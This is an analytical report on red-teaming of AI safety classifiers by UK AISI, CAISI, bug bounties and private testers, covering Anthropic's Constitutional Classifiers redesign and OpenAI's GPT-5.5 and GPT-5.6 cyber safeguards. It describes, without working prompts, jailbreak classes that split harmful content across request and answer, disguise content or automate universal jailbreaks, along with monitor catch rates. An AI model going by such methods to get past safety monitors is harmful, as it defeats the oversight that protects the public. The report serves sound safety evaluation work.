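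UK AISI may have done better because it had months to test and could see the monitor's reasoning, rather than because government testers are more skilled. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving private assessors a version close to the public one by default, with more access if the work requires it. FAR.AI came close to UK AISI's result on GPT-5 in a week, which suggests a skilled private team with the same access might have matched it.

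FAR.AI's account of that week is more alarming than the one in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI wrote that FAR.AI had found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) says that the organisation managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release. Both accounts could be true. The attack may have bypassed the real-time safeguards but made the answers worse, and bans are a further layer that does not operate in real time. FAR.AI lists UK AISI among its funders, so the line between government and private testing is not entirely clear.

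Other private work on these products covered different risks. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Agent would help a beginner by having contractors with no background in biology answer questions about making two biological agents, with and without the tool. The average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one. For GPT-5, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI made some changes before release and left others for later. Microsoft's red team ran almost a million hostile conversations across 18 kinds of harm and found that tailored attacks over several messages sometimes worked, though the results were usually only moderately severe.

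The total amount of red-teaming on GPT-5 is uncertain. In August, CyberScoop quoted the system card as listing more than 9,000 hours. The card now lists more than 5,000 hours, by over 400 outside testers and experts, across all subjects.

OpenAI kept looking for universal jailbreaks after both releases. On the day it launched ChatGPT Agent, it invited researchers to apply to its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which challenged them to find one jailbreak that would get the agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical set. It opened the same challenge for GPT-5 on 5 September, four weeks after releasing the model.

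## Anthropic's classifiers, 2024 to 2025: when a finding led to a redesign

OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in many small steps. Anthropic worked with the same two institutes over roughly the same period, and says one of their findings led it to rebuild a safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, instead of patching it.

### How the classifiers work

The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on which content to block and which to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns such rules into training data. A helpful-only model writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Other tools translate and reword these examples and combine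 them with known jailbreaks, and a language model generates new attacks. The researchers also mix in harmless text so that the classifiers don't block too much. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the user's request and another scores Claude's answer after each token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic trained the second classifier to predict from the start of an answer whether the whole answer would be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because the check doesn't wait for the full answer, users can read the answer while Claude is still writing it.

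### The cost in computing and refusals

Classifiers require extra computing power and block some people who mean no harm. The first prototype that Anthropic opened to outside attack covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

Anthropic tested this prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It invited 405 people, and about 183 of them took an active part, together spending more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because an ordinary software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

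Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version on a smaller model, for chemical weapons only. It refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude alone, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The new version also raised computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. But the human red-teamers had attacked the expensive prototype, so the paper doesn't show that any single system was both affordable and able to withstand skilled people.

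Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since an attack that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. In nine reports, such attacks got reasonably detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions. Like OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues assume that a beginner making a weapon would need sustained help, and they add that a beginner couldn't tell wrong answers from right ones. If they are right, partial jailbreaks matter much less, but the bounty could not test this.

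Anthropic also ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, scheduled for 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). They took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions only one universal jailbreak from its bounty programme. Perhaps the other successful participants had combined several methods.

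Anthropic began using the classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents them as the central part of a stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Like OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic acted as a precaution, without having established that its model was that capable. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

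### What the government testers found

Anthropic described the institutes' findings in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. CAISI and UK AISI had attacked several versions of the classifiers, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, before those models came out. The weaknesses they found before and after deployment included ways to mislead the classifiers about what they were checking, ways to disguise harmful content, and an automated method for turning a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

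Anthropic said it had patched the weaknesses that misled the classifiers and had improved its detection and filtering to deal with disguised content. It was still using the jailbreak from the automated method to improve its safeguards, so that jailbreak may not have been fully fixed when the post appeared. One sophisticated universal jailbreak, it said, had led it to "fundamentally restructure" the safeguard architecture to address the whole class of weakness behind it.

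The post doesn't specify how many weaknesses there were, which institute found each one, how long any repair took, or which weaknesses were in a product already on sale. As with OpenAI, neither UK AISI nor NIST added details of its own, so Anthropic is the only source for the claim that a government finding caused the redesign.

### Patching an exploit and removing its class

Before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had planned for two kinds of repair. In its May 2025 safeguards report, it estimated that it could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but that attacks revealing a fundamental weakness might need new techniques or a new architecture, which would take weeks to months.

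For the quick repair, a language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic trains a new classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty, split into an earlier and a later half. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. It also blocked more innocent requests, with false alarms on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

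The retrained classifier also stopped attacks it had not seen in training, so retraining was much better than blocking the exact wording of one attack. But the later attacks came from the same bounty and targeted the same system, so they probably resembled the earlier ones. A new kind of attack might have done better, and Anthropic expected some attacks to get around this method entirely.

Retraining is also of limited use when the classifier lacks the information it needs. A classifier that receives only Claude's answer can't reliably catch an answer that is harmful only in combination with the question. Training on more examples may lead it to flag odd-looking answers, but then it will block more harmless ones too. The lasting fix is to give it the question as well.

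In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a weakness of this sort in Anthropic's older design. The classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and attackers could make each look harmless. But the attacks also made the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The attack UK AISI used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before any released product had these classifiers, had barely reduced that model's score. So the classifiers may have made jailbreaks less useful even when they failed to stop them. But the gap between 32.3% and 49% worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggested that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

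### The new architecture

Anthropic's researchers replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then checks the answer together with the request as Claude writes it. They could use the existing input classifier without special training. But the classifier they used was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system took about 50% more computing power to run.

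Two further versions cost less to run. In the first, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one. Because the small classifier referred suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, it could raise many false alarms without annoying users.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

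score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here each a is an activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Claude has already calculated the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The combination worked better than a pair of ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

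The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' published results for the four versions. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
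| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

At the old system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have revealed about four serious weaknesses, so finding two could be luck. But together, the three newer versions had eight, where the old rate would predict about 19, and that difference is hard to attribute to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the old system guarded a different Claude model and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments for the two-stage test.

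The final version saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the higher figure is for the chemical-weapons classifier of January 2025. The system that the exchange classifier replaced already refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the redesign.

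Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two versions. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote but don't identify the experts. The experts could have been from CAISI or UK AISI, which had already built an automated system for Anthropic's classifiers, or from a good private team.

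### Whether the redesign can be traced to the institutes

The exchange classifier is the most likely candidate for the restructuring that Anthropic announced in September 2025. It changed the system's structure to remove a class of weakness, and the attacks it was meant to stop closely resemble some that the institutes had reported. Anthropic also tested it on Claude Opus 4, one of the models the institutes had worked on. The final version is a poor candidate because Anthropic did not measure its performance on real traffic until December.

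But no published document connects the jailbreak to the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues say "additional testing" revealed the old design's weaknesses, but they don't say who did the testing. In the acknowledgements, they thank CAISI, UK AISI and the private testers FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system. They report that bounty participants had found four universal jailbreaks for the old design, after an average of 27 hours of work, so Anthropic had other reasons to replace it. The government finding may have been the decisive reason, as the company implied in September, or it may have been one of several.

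Anthropic still had to patch individual jailbreaks after the redesign. In an early 2026 risk report, it said it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks it had learned of through its bounty and outside red-teaming. It admitted that the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped but didn't say how long. It knew of no universal jailbreak for these classifiers that had been made public since May 2025. It added that many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one might also close others that nobody had reported. Anthropic presented this as a possibility and had not measured it, but it is a good reason to prefer repairs that address a whole class of jailbreaks.

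### The nuclear classifier

The US government had a different role in Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which it helped write. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. A private company would struggle to design such a classifier alone, because much of the knowledge needed to tell dangerous questions from innocent ones is secret.

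According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first red-teamed Claude for a year in a secure environment. They then listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's classification low enough to share it with Anthropic, which built the classifier from it. The company could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

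In this preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In real traffic, however, conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and most are presumably innocent. The test included only a few hundred prompts, roughly a quarter of them harmless, which was too few to detect a false-alarm rate of, say, one in a thousand.

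The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Anthropic then used another tool to summarise several flagged conversations together, and this step correctly identified the news discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a small but useful test, because nobody had written those prompts to suit the classifier.

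The partnership produced a new safeguard rather than a repair, so there is no repair time to measure. The NNSA gave Anthropic an outside judgement on whether the classifier separated acceptable from harmful content correctly, whereas the institutes testing the biological safeguards mainly tried to get around limits the company had set. However, the NNSA had helped design the classifier it was judging, and the published results come from Anthropic. The company planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

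### Access and the bug bounty

Anthropic concluded from its work with CAISI and UK AISI that testers find more vulnerabilities when they have more information about the system. In its September 2025 post, Anthropic described giving the institutes prototypes of the safeguards before release, along with versions of Claude that had none, some, or all of the protections. The testers could therefore develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. They also received details of the architecture, a record of known weaknesses, and the specific requests the classifiers were supposed to block.

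The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed whether a small change brought an attack closer to success. An ordinary attacker learns only whether the system blocked an attempt. Such feedback is especially useful to automated methods, though Anthropic didn't say whether the institutes' automated system used it. Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day during critical phases, whereas OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week.

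The bug bounty gave Anthropic a larger and more varied group of attackers with much less access. The company ran a round on an older Claude model before launching Opus 4, then made the programme permanent. In May 2025 it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. By early 2026 the maximum was $45,000 and more than 100 people took part each month, according to Anthropic. Participants try to get answers to eight questions about biology. They sign a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from sharing a working jailbreak while Anthropic fixes the weakness.

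Anthropic believes that a bounty catches the common weaknesses and expert teams catch the subtle ones. Bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks in the old design, which suggests that the division is less neat. Even so, Anthropic seems to have learned more about the design's flaws from the institutes' findings, perhaps because the institutes' testers knew how it worked.

Anthropic has also used the bounty to retest its classifiers. It generally runs a dedicated round before deploying a significant change to them, and the figures for the newer versions come from these rounds. They are better evidence than an internal test because participants earn money by showing that the fix is inadequate, but Anthropic still writes the questions, sets the rewards and grades the answers. CAISI and UK AISI also attacked versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results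 for those tests. Anthropic built another classifier for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and as of July it still listed both the bounty and testing by the two institutes among its safety measures.

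## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, April to July 2026: fixes made against a release date

By 2026 language models had become good enough at breaking into computers that OpenAI guarded against cyber misuse much as it did against biological misuse. UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, and GPT-5.6, which it released to the general public on 9 July. It found universal jailbreaks in both. Each time, OpenAI changed the safeguards and went ahead with the release.

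### What GPT-5.5 could do

UK AISI also measured GPT-5.5's hacking skills and published its results on 30 April, a week after the release. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The only earlier model to complete it was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 runs. Anthropic had announced Mythos earlier in April and estimated that other companies would need six to eighteen months to release something comparable, but OpenAI did so within weeks.

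The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. GPT-5.5 also failed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed by then. Still, a jailbreak matters more when the model can sometimes complete an attack from start to finish, because the user doesn't need to understand every step.

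OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and used the same kind of two-stage monitoring as in biology. It reserved some riskier work, such as searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale, for customers vetted through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It is hard to decide which work to restrict, and OpenAI's outside advisers said that many kinds of authorised vulnerability research should stay open to everyone.

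### A six-hour jailbreak and an unverified repair

UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. With it, the model produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when it acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked because the version it received was misconfigured, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

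The evidence for this case is better than for the 2025 repairs, when UK AISI mostly referred readers to the developers. This time UK AISI reported the jailbreak and the failed verification in its own evaluation, which Digital Watch and other outlets covered. OpenAI had already disclosed both on the day of release.

The accounts differ on which version had the fault. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts it in the "deployed version", which sounds like the public product, while OpenAI puts it in the version provided to UK AISI. OpenAI's wording is more specific, and The Decoder was paraphrasing, so the fault was probably in UK AISI's version. If it was in the public product, users may have had weaker safeguards than OpenAI intended.

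OpenAI hasn't explained what the fault was, when anyone noticed it, or why it couldn't give UK AISI a corrected copy before the release. It also gave no dates for the report or the updates, so the time to fix is unknown. Engineers could likely correct a configuration fault in days, and the original attack took only six hours to develop, so a retest probably wouldn't have delayed the release for long. A week after the release, UK AISI still described the final version as unverified. UK AISI's blog lists no later post about a retest.

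OpenAI had other evidence that the safeguards had improved. Private red-teamers had also attacked them, and OpenAI reported that the final configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. It did not report the same for UK AISI's jailbreak, although it presumably tested that jailbreak too.

GPT-5.5 itself followed OpenAI's policy slightly less reliably than GPT-5.4 on difficult cyber examples drawn from real use (92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4%). OpenAI therefore depended more on the monitors around the model, which UK AISI had just bypassed.

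### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It classed all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology, one level below Critical, the top of its scale.

At first only a small group of trusted partners could use the GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government asked it to start with a limited preview. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. This is OpenAI's account alone, and it doesn't name the officials or give their reasons. The request came in the same month as the US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the government may have become more willing to intervene in releases.

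The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI had judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period", and in July it made the broader claim that they were sufficient for general availability. The June card's chapter on safeguards does not mention any testing of them by UK AISI. OpenAI may have told its partners privately about the jailbreaks UK AISI was finding, but the public learned of them only on 9 July.

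The delay was probably useful. Four private red-teaming organisations had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June and tested it for more than a month, so their work continued into the preview. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release, states that OpenAI mitigated all their findings before the launch. If OpenAI had released the models to everyone on 26 June, it might have had to fix some of those weaknesses while the public was using them.

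### A universal jailbreak in every round

UK AISI and OpenAI again worked in rounds of attack and repair. They completed "several" rounds before the July release, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round. OpenAI did not publish the number of rounds or jailbreaks, or how long each one took. It wrote only that the jailbreaks "were often developed within hours".

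Some of them let the model work through long tasks as an agent, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. Unlike some attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers, they also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, judging by its scores on public hacking benchmarks.

An outsider would probably have needed much longer than a few hours. As in 2025, the testers could read the monitor's chain of thought and OpenAI's policy. They also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, and they knew OpenAI's systems from a year of earlier work. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers used it on GPT-5.6.

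The four private organisations had nearly the same access as UK AISI and were also looking for universal jailbreaks. Comparing the results could have settled whether skilled private teams can match UK AISI under those conditions, but OpenAI didn't publish how many jailbreaks the private teams found or how long they took to find them.

OpenAI said that by the launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI had reported. This is more guarded than its statement that it had mitigated all the private testers' findings. The difference in wording may be accidental, or it may mean that some of UK AISI's jailbreaks still partly worked. OpenAI did not report a final retest by UK AISI, but it did report that UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

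### Blocking one jailbreak and resisting the next

A developer can check fairly easily whether a fix blocks a reported jailbreak by running the same attack again. Resistance to the next jailbreak is much harder to measure because nobody has written that attack yet. About the best a developer can do is ask capable people to attack the repaired system from scratch and record how long they take to find a new jailbreak.

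UK AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6 were a test of this kind. After the first round, OpenAI had already strengthened the system in response to the testers' reports, and they still found universal jailbreaks. This suggests that OpenAI was fixing individual jailbreaks while many others still worked. The safeguards may still have been improving. If the first jailbreak took two hours and the last took two days, the system had become much stronger, even though it would still be true that the jailbreaks often took hours. OpenAI didn't publish the time per round, which would have been the most useful number here.

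OpenAI has its own reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A serious attack takes an agent dozens or hundreds of turns. An attacker who needs a fresh trick for every turn faces rapidly worsening odds. Suppose each trick works with probability p and the results are independent. The chance of getting through n turns without a refusal is then

pⁿ

If p is 95% and n is 100, the chance that every turn succeeds is about 0.6%. The attacker can retry a failed turn, but this takes time and may draw attention to the account. A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty because the same trick keeps working. UK AISI found one in every round, and this was the kind of weakness OpenAI most wanted to prevent.

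### OpenAI's layers and the tenfold claim

OpenAI thinks any model, including GPT-5.6, will probably have some universal jailbreaks. It aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find one. If they succeed, other safeguards are meant to interrupt the rest of the attack.

For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations as it writes, much like the probe in Anthropic's newer system. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI kept the two monitors used for GPT-5.5 as a further layer behind the classifiers. It also kept its monitoring across conversations, its bans and its vetting of customers for the most sensitive capabilities.

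Monitoring was weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the full system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material and 94.8% of the dangerous biological material. As in biology, an attacker who makes many requests would probably trigger the monitor, unless a universal jailbreak makes it fail every time. In that case, bans are the main remaining protection. OpenAI has published no test of how quickly it would have banned someone using UK AISI's jailbreaks.

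OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its previous models. It didn't explain how it counted this activity or how much of it was actually harmful. Some of it was innocent, because OpenAI warned that the stricter blocking would interfere with legitimate users' work and gave them a button to retry a request on a less capable model.

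The increase more likely came from OpenAI blocking a wider range of activity, perhaps with help from the new classifiers, than from better detection by the monitors. OpenAI found that its reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, and the full system's catch rate in cybersecurity was 81.6% in the June card and 80.6% in the July one. Blocking more activity is an imprecise method, but its advantage over patching is that it can also stop attacks that nobody has reported yet.

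The tenfold claim does not appear in the summary of the June card. OpenAI introduced it in July, explaining that it was being more conservative while it strengthened the system against attackers who adapt. OpenAI may therefore have tightened the blocking during the preview, and UK AISI's repeated successes would have been a good reason to. It hasn't confirmed either point.

### The automated search for jailbreaks

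OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, measured in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work. The searches tried attacks on the model and its safeguards, and some used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an attacking model according to what has worked.

OpenAI measured how dangerous a jailbreak was by counting how many tasks the jailbroken model solved on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. This is a better measure than counting forbidden answers, because an attacker needs the model to finish a job that can involve hundreds of steps.

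OpenAI published the results for the best jailbreak it found this way:

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without a jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, so the safeguards caused almost all of the drop to 10%. The repairs then blocked the remaining 10%. OpenAI gave the same figures in the preview card, so it had finished the repairs by 26 June.

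The 0% figure covers only that one attack. OpenAI did not publish the result of a fresh search against the repaired system, which would have been better evidence of how it would withstand new attacks. UK AISI's experts had meanwhile found, within hours, jailbreaks that kept working through long agentic tasks, so the earlier search had evidently missed some attacks that people could find. The experts may have found some of these before OpenAI finished its repairs, but UK AISI expected similar jailbreaks to be found in the system that OpenAI was about to release.

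The size of the search measures effort and is only weak evidence of how safe the model is. The search will probably be more useful after the launch, when OpenAI plans to run it continuously. An automated search can repeat thousands of old attacks each time engineers change the product, and catch fixes that have stopped working. OpenAI also promised further outside testing and said it had a team ready to respond quickly to new reports.

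### What OpenAI reported in August

OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT on 6 August, four weeks after the general release. The July versions remained in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update published that day, that the new versions had the same safeguards as the July ones. The update didn't mention any jailbreak that OpenAI had found or fixed since the launch, or any new round of testing with UK AISI.

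OpenAI may have made repairs without reporting them. A company can retrain a classifier and still describe the result as the same set of safeguards, and it has good reason not to advertise a weakness it has only just closed. The update does include new scores for how often the models themselves, without the monitors, followed OpenAI's cyber policy:

| Difficult cyber examples | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
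|---|---|---|---|
| From real use | 92.8% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Synthetic | 97.5% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

Both versions of Sol did better than GPT-5.5, but the change from July to August was mixed. These scores come mostly from requests that were not designed to defeat the safeguards. On OpenAI's separate test of skilled jailbreaking, which also leaves out the monitors, Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors in both months. The training made the model better at recognising harmful requests, but apparently not at resisting expert jailbreakers.

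In late August, the online version of the July card still had OpenAI's original account of the UK AISI tests. UK AISI doesn't seem to have published its own account. By late November, its blog listed the GPT-5.5 evaluation but no post about GPT-5.6's safeguards, and its September post on GPT-6 Astra covered that model's behaviour in simulations. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether the additional testing promised in July took place, or what it found.

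### Whether the testing worked

The case for the testing is that it found serious weaknesses and OpenAI acted on them. Without UK AISI, OpenAI might have released GPT-5.5 with a jailbreak that defeated its cyber safeguards on every query OpenAI had supplied, and GPT-5.6 with several more. UK AISI's work was still needed even though OpenAI had used a lot of computing power in its own search.

Requiring that testers find no jailbreaks would also be unreasonable. UK AISI's red team said in 2025 that it had broken every model it had tried, so no developer could release anything under that rule. Delay also has a downside. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that defenders should have the chance to use it before attackers' tools improve.

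On the less favourable reading, the testing failed to influence the most important decision, which was whether to release the models. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had been unable to confirm the repair. In July it released GPT-5.6 although every round of testing had produced a universal jailbreak and the testers expected more. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has said that the findings delayed either release. A request from the US government did keep GPT-5.6 from the general public for 13 days, and OpenAI says that request followed a briefing on its plans and the models' capabilities.

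Much of the disagreement is about how long a real attacker would need. OpenAI wants a universal jailbreak to take considerable time and effort, and the only published measurements are six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6. If special access made UK AISI fifty times faster, OpenAI has a reasonable case, because an attacker without that access would need about 300 hours instead of six, giving OpenAI weeks to notice. If it made UK AISI only three times faster, a skilled person could finish in a weekend. OpenAI and UK AISI could settle this fairly easily by timing an equally skilled team on an ordinary account with the bans left on.

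The testing succeeded in finding flaws, but there is little sign that it influenced OpenAI's decision to release either model. The stricter blocking in GPT-5.6 may be its main wider effect, if OpenAI introduced it because of UK AISI's findings. The April release is the harder of the two to defend. No developer can promise that testers will never find another jailbreak, but OpenAI could have given UK AISI a working copy of the repaired system and waited for the result.

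## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a model withdrawn, repaired and returned in under three weeks

Two weeks before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, the US government took a much stronger step against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new safeguard. Researchers at Amazon, not government testers, had found the weakness that led to the order. But the US government and UK AISI had both tried to break the model's safeguards before its release, and Anthropic says CAISI tested the repair.

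### The release and the testing before it

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to the cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, through which it had shared Mythos Preview in April. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards meant to stop everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

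Unlike earlier Claude models, Fable 5 has classifiers that pass suspicious requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system tells the user when this happens. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, and admitted that some of the diverted requests would be harmless. It also began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days so its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

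Fable 5 did well in testing before release. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued after the suspension, put total testing time at thousands of hours, counting work by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff, and said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

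The statement did not mention Anthropic's disclosure at launch that UK AISI "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. UK AISI had needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so Fable 5 may well have been harder to break. But Anthropic did not say how long the brief test lasted, and a few more days might have been enough. CyberScoop noted at launch that Anthropic had also not said whether testers had found partial jailbreaks, which is the kind Amazon found, by Anthropic's account.

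### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about this, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which draws on reporting by Politico and others, dates the warning to Thursday 11 June.

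It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Amazon had taken its findings to Anthropic first, and that Jassy's concerns were about frontier models in general. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also its largest investor and main cloud provider, so it too stood to lose money from a suspension.

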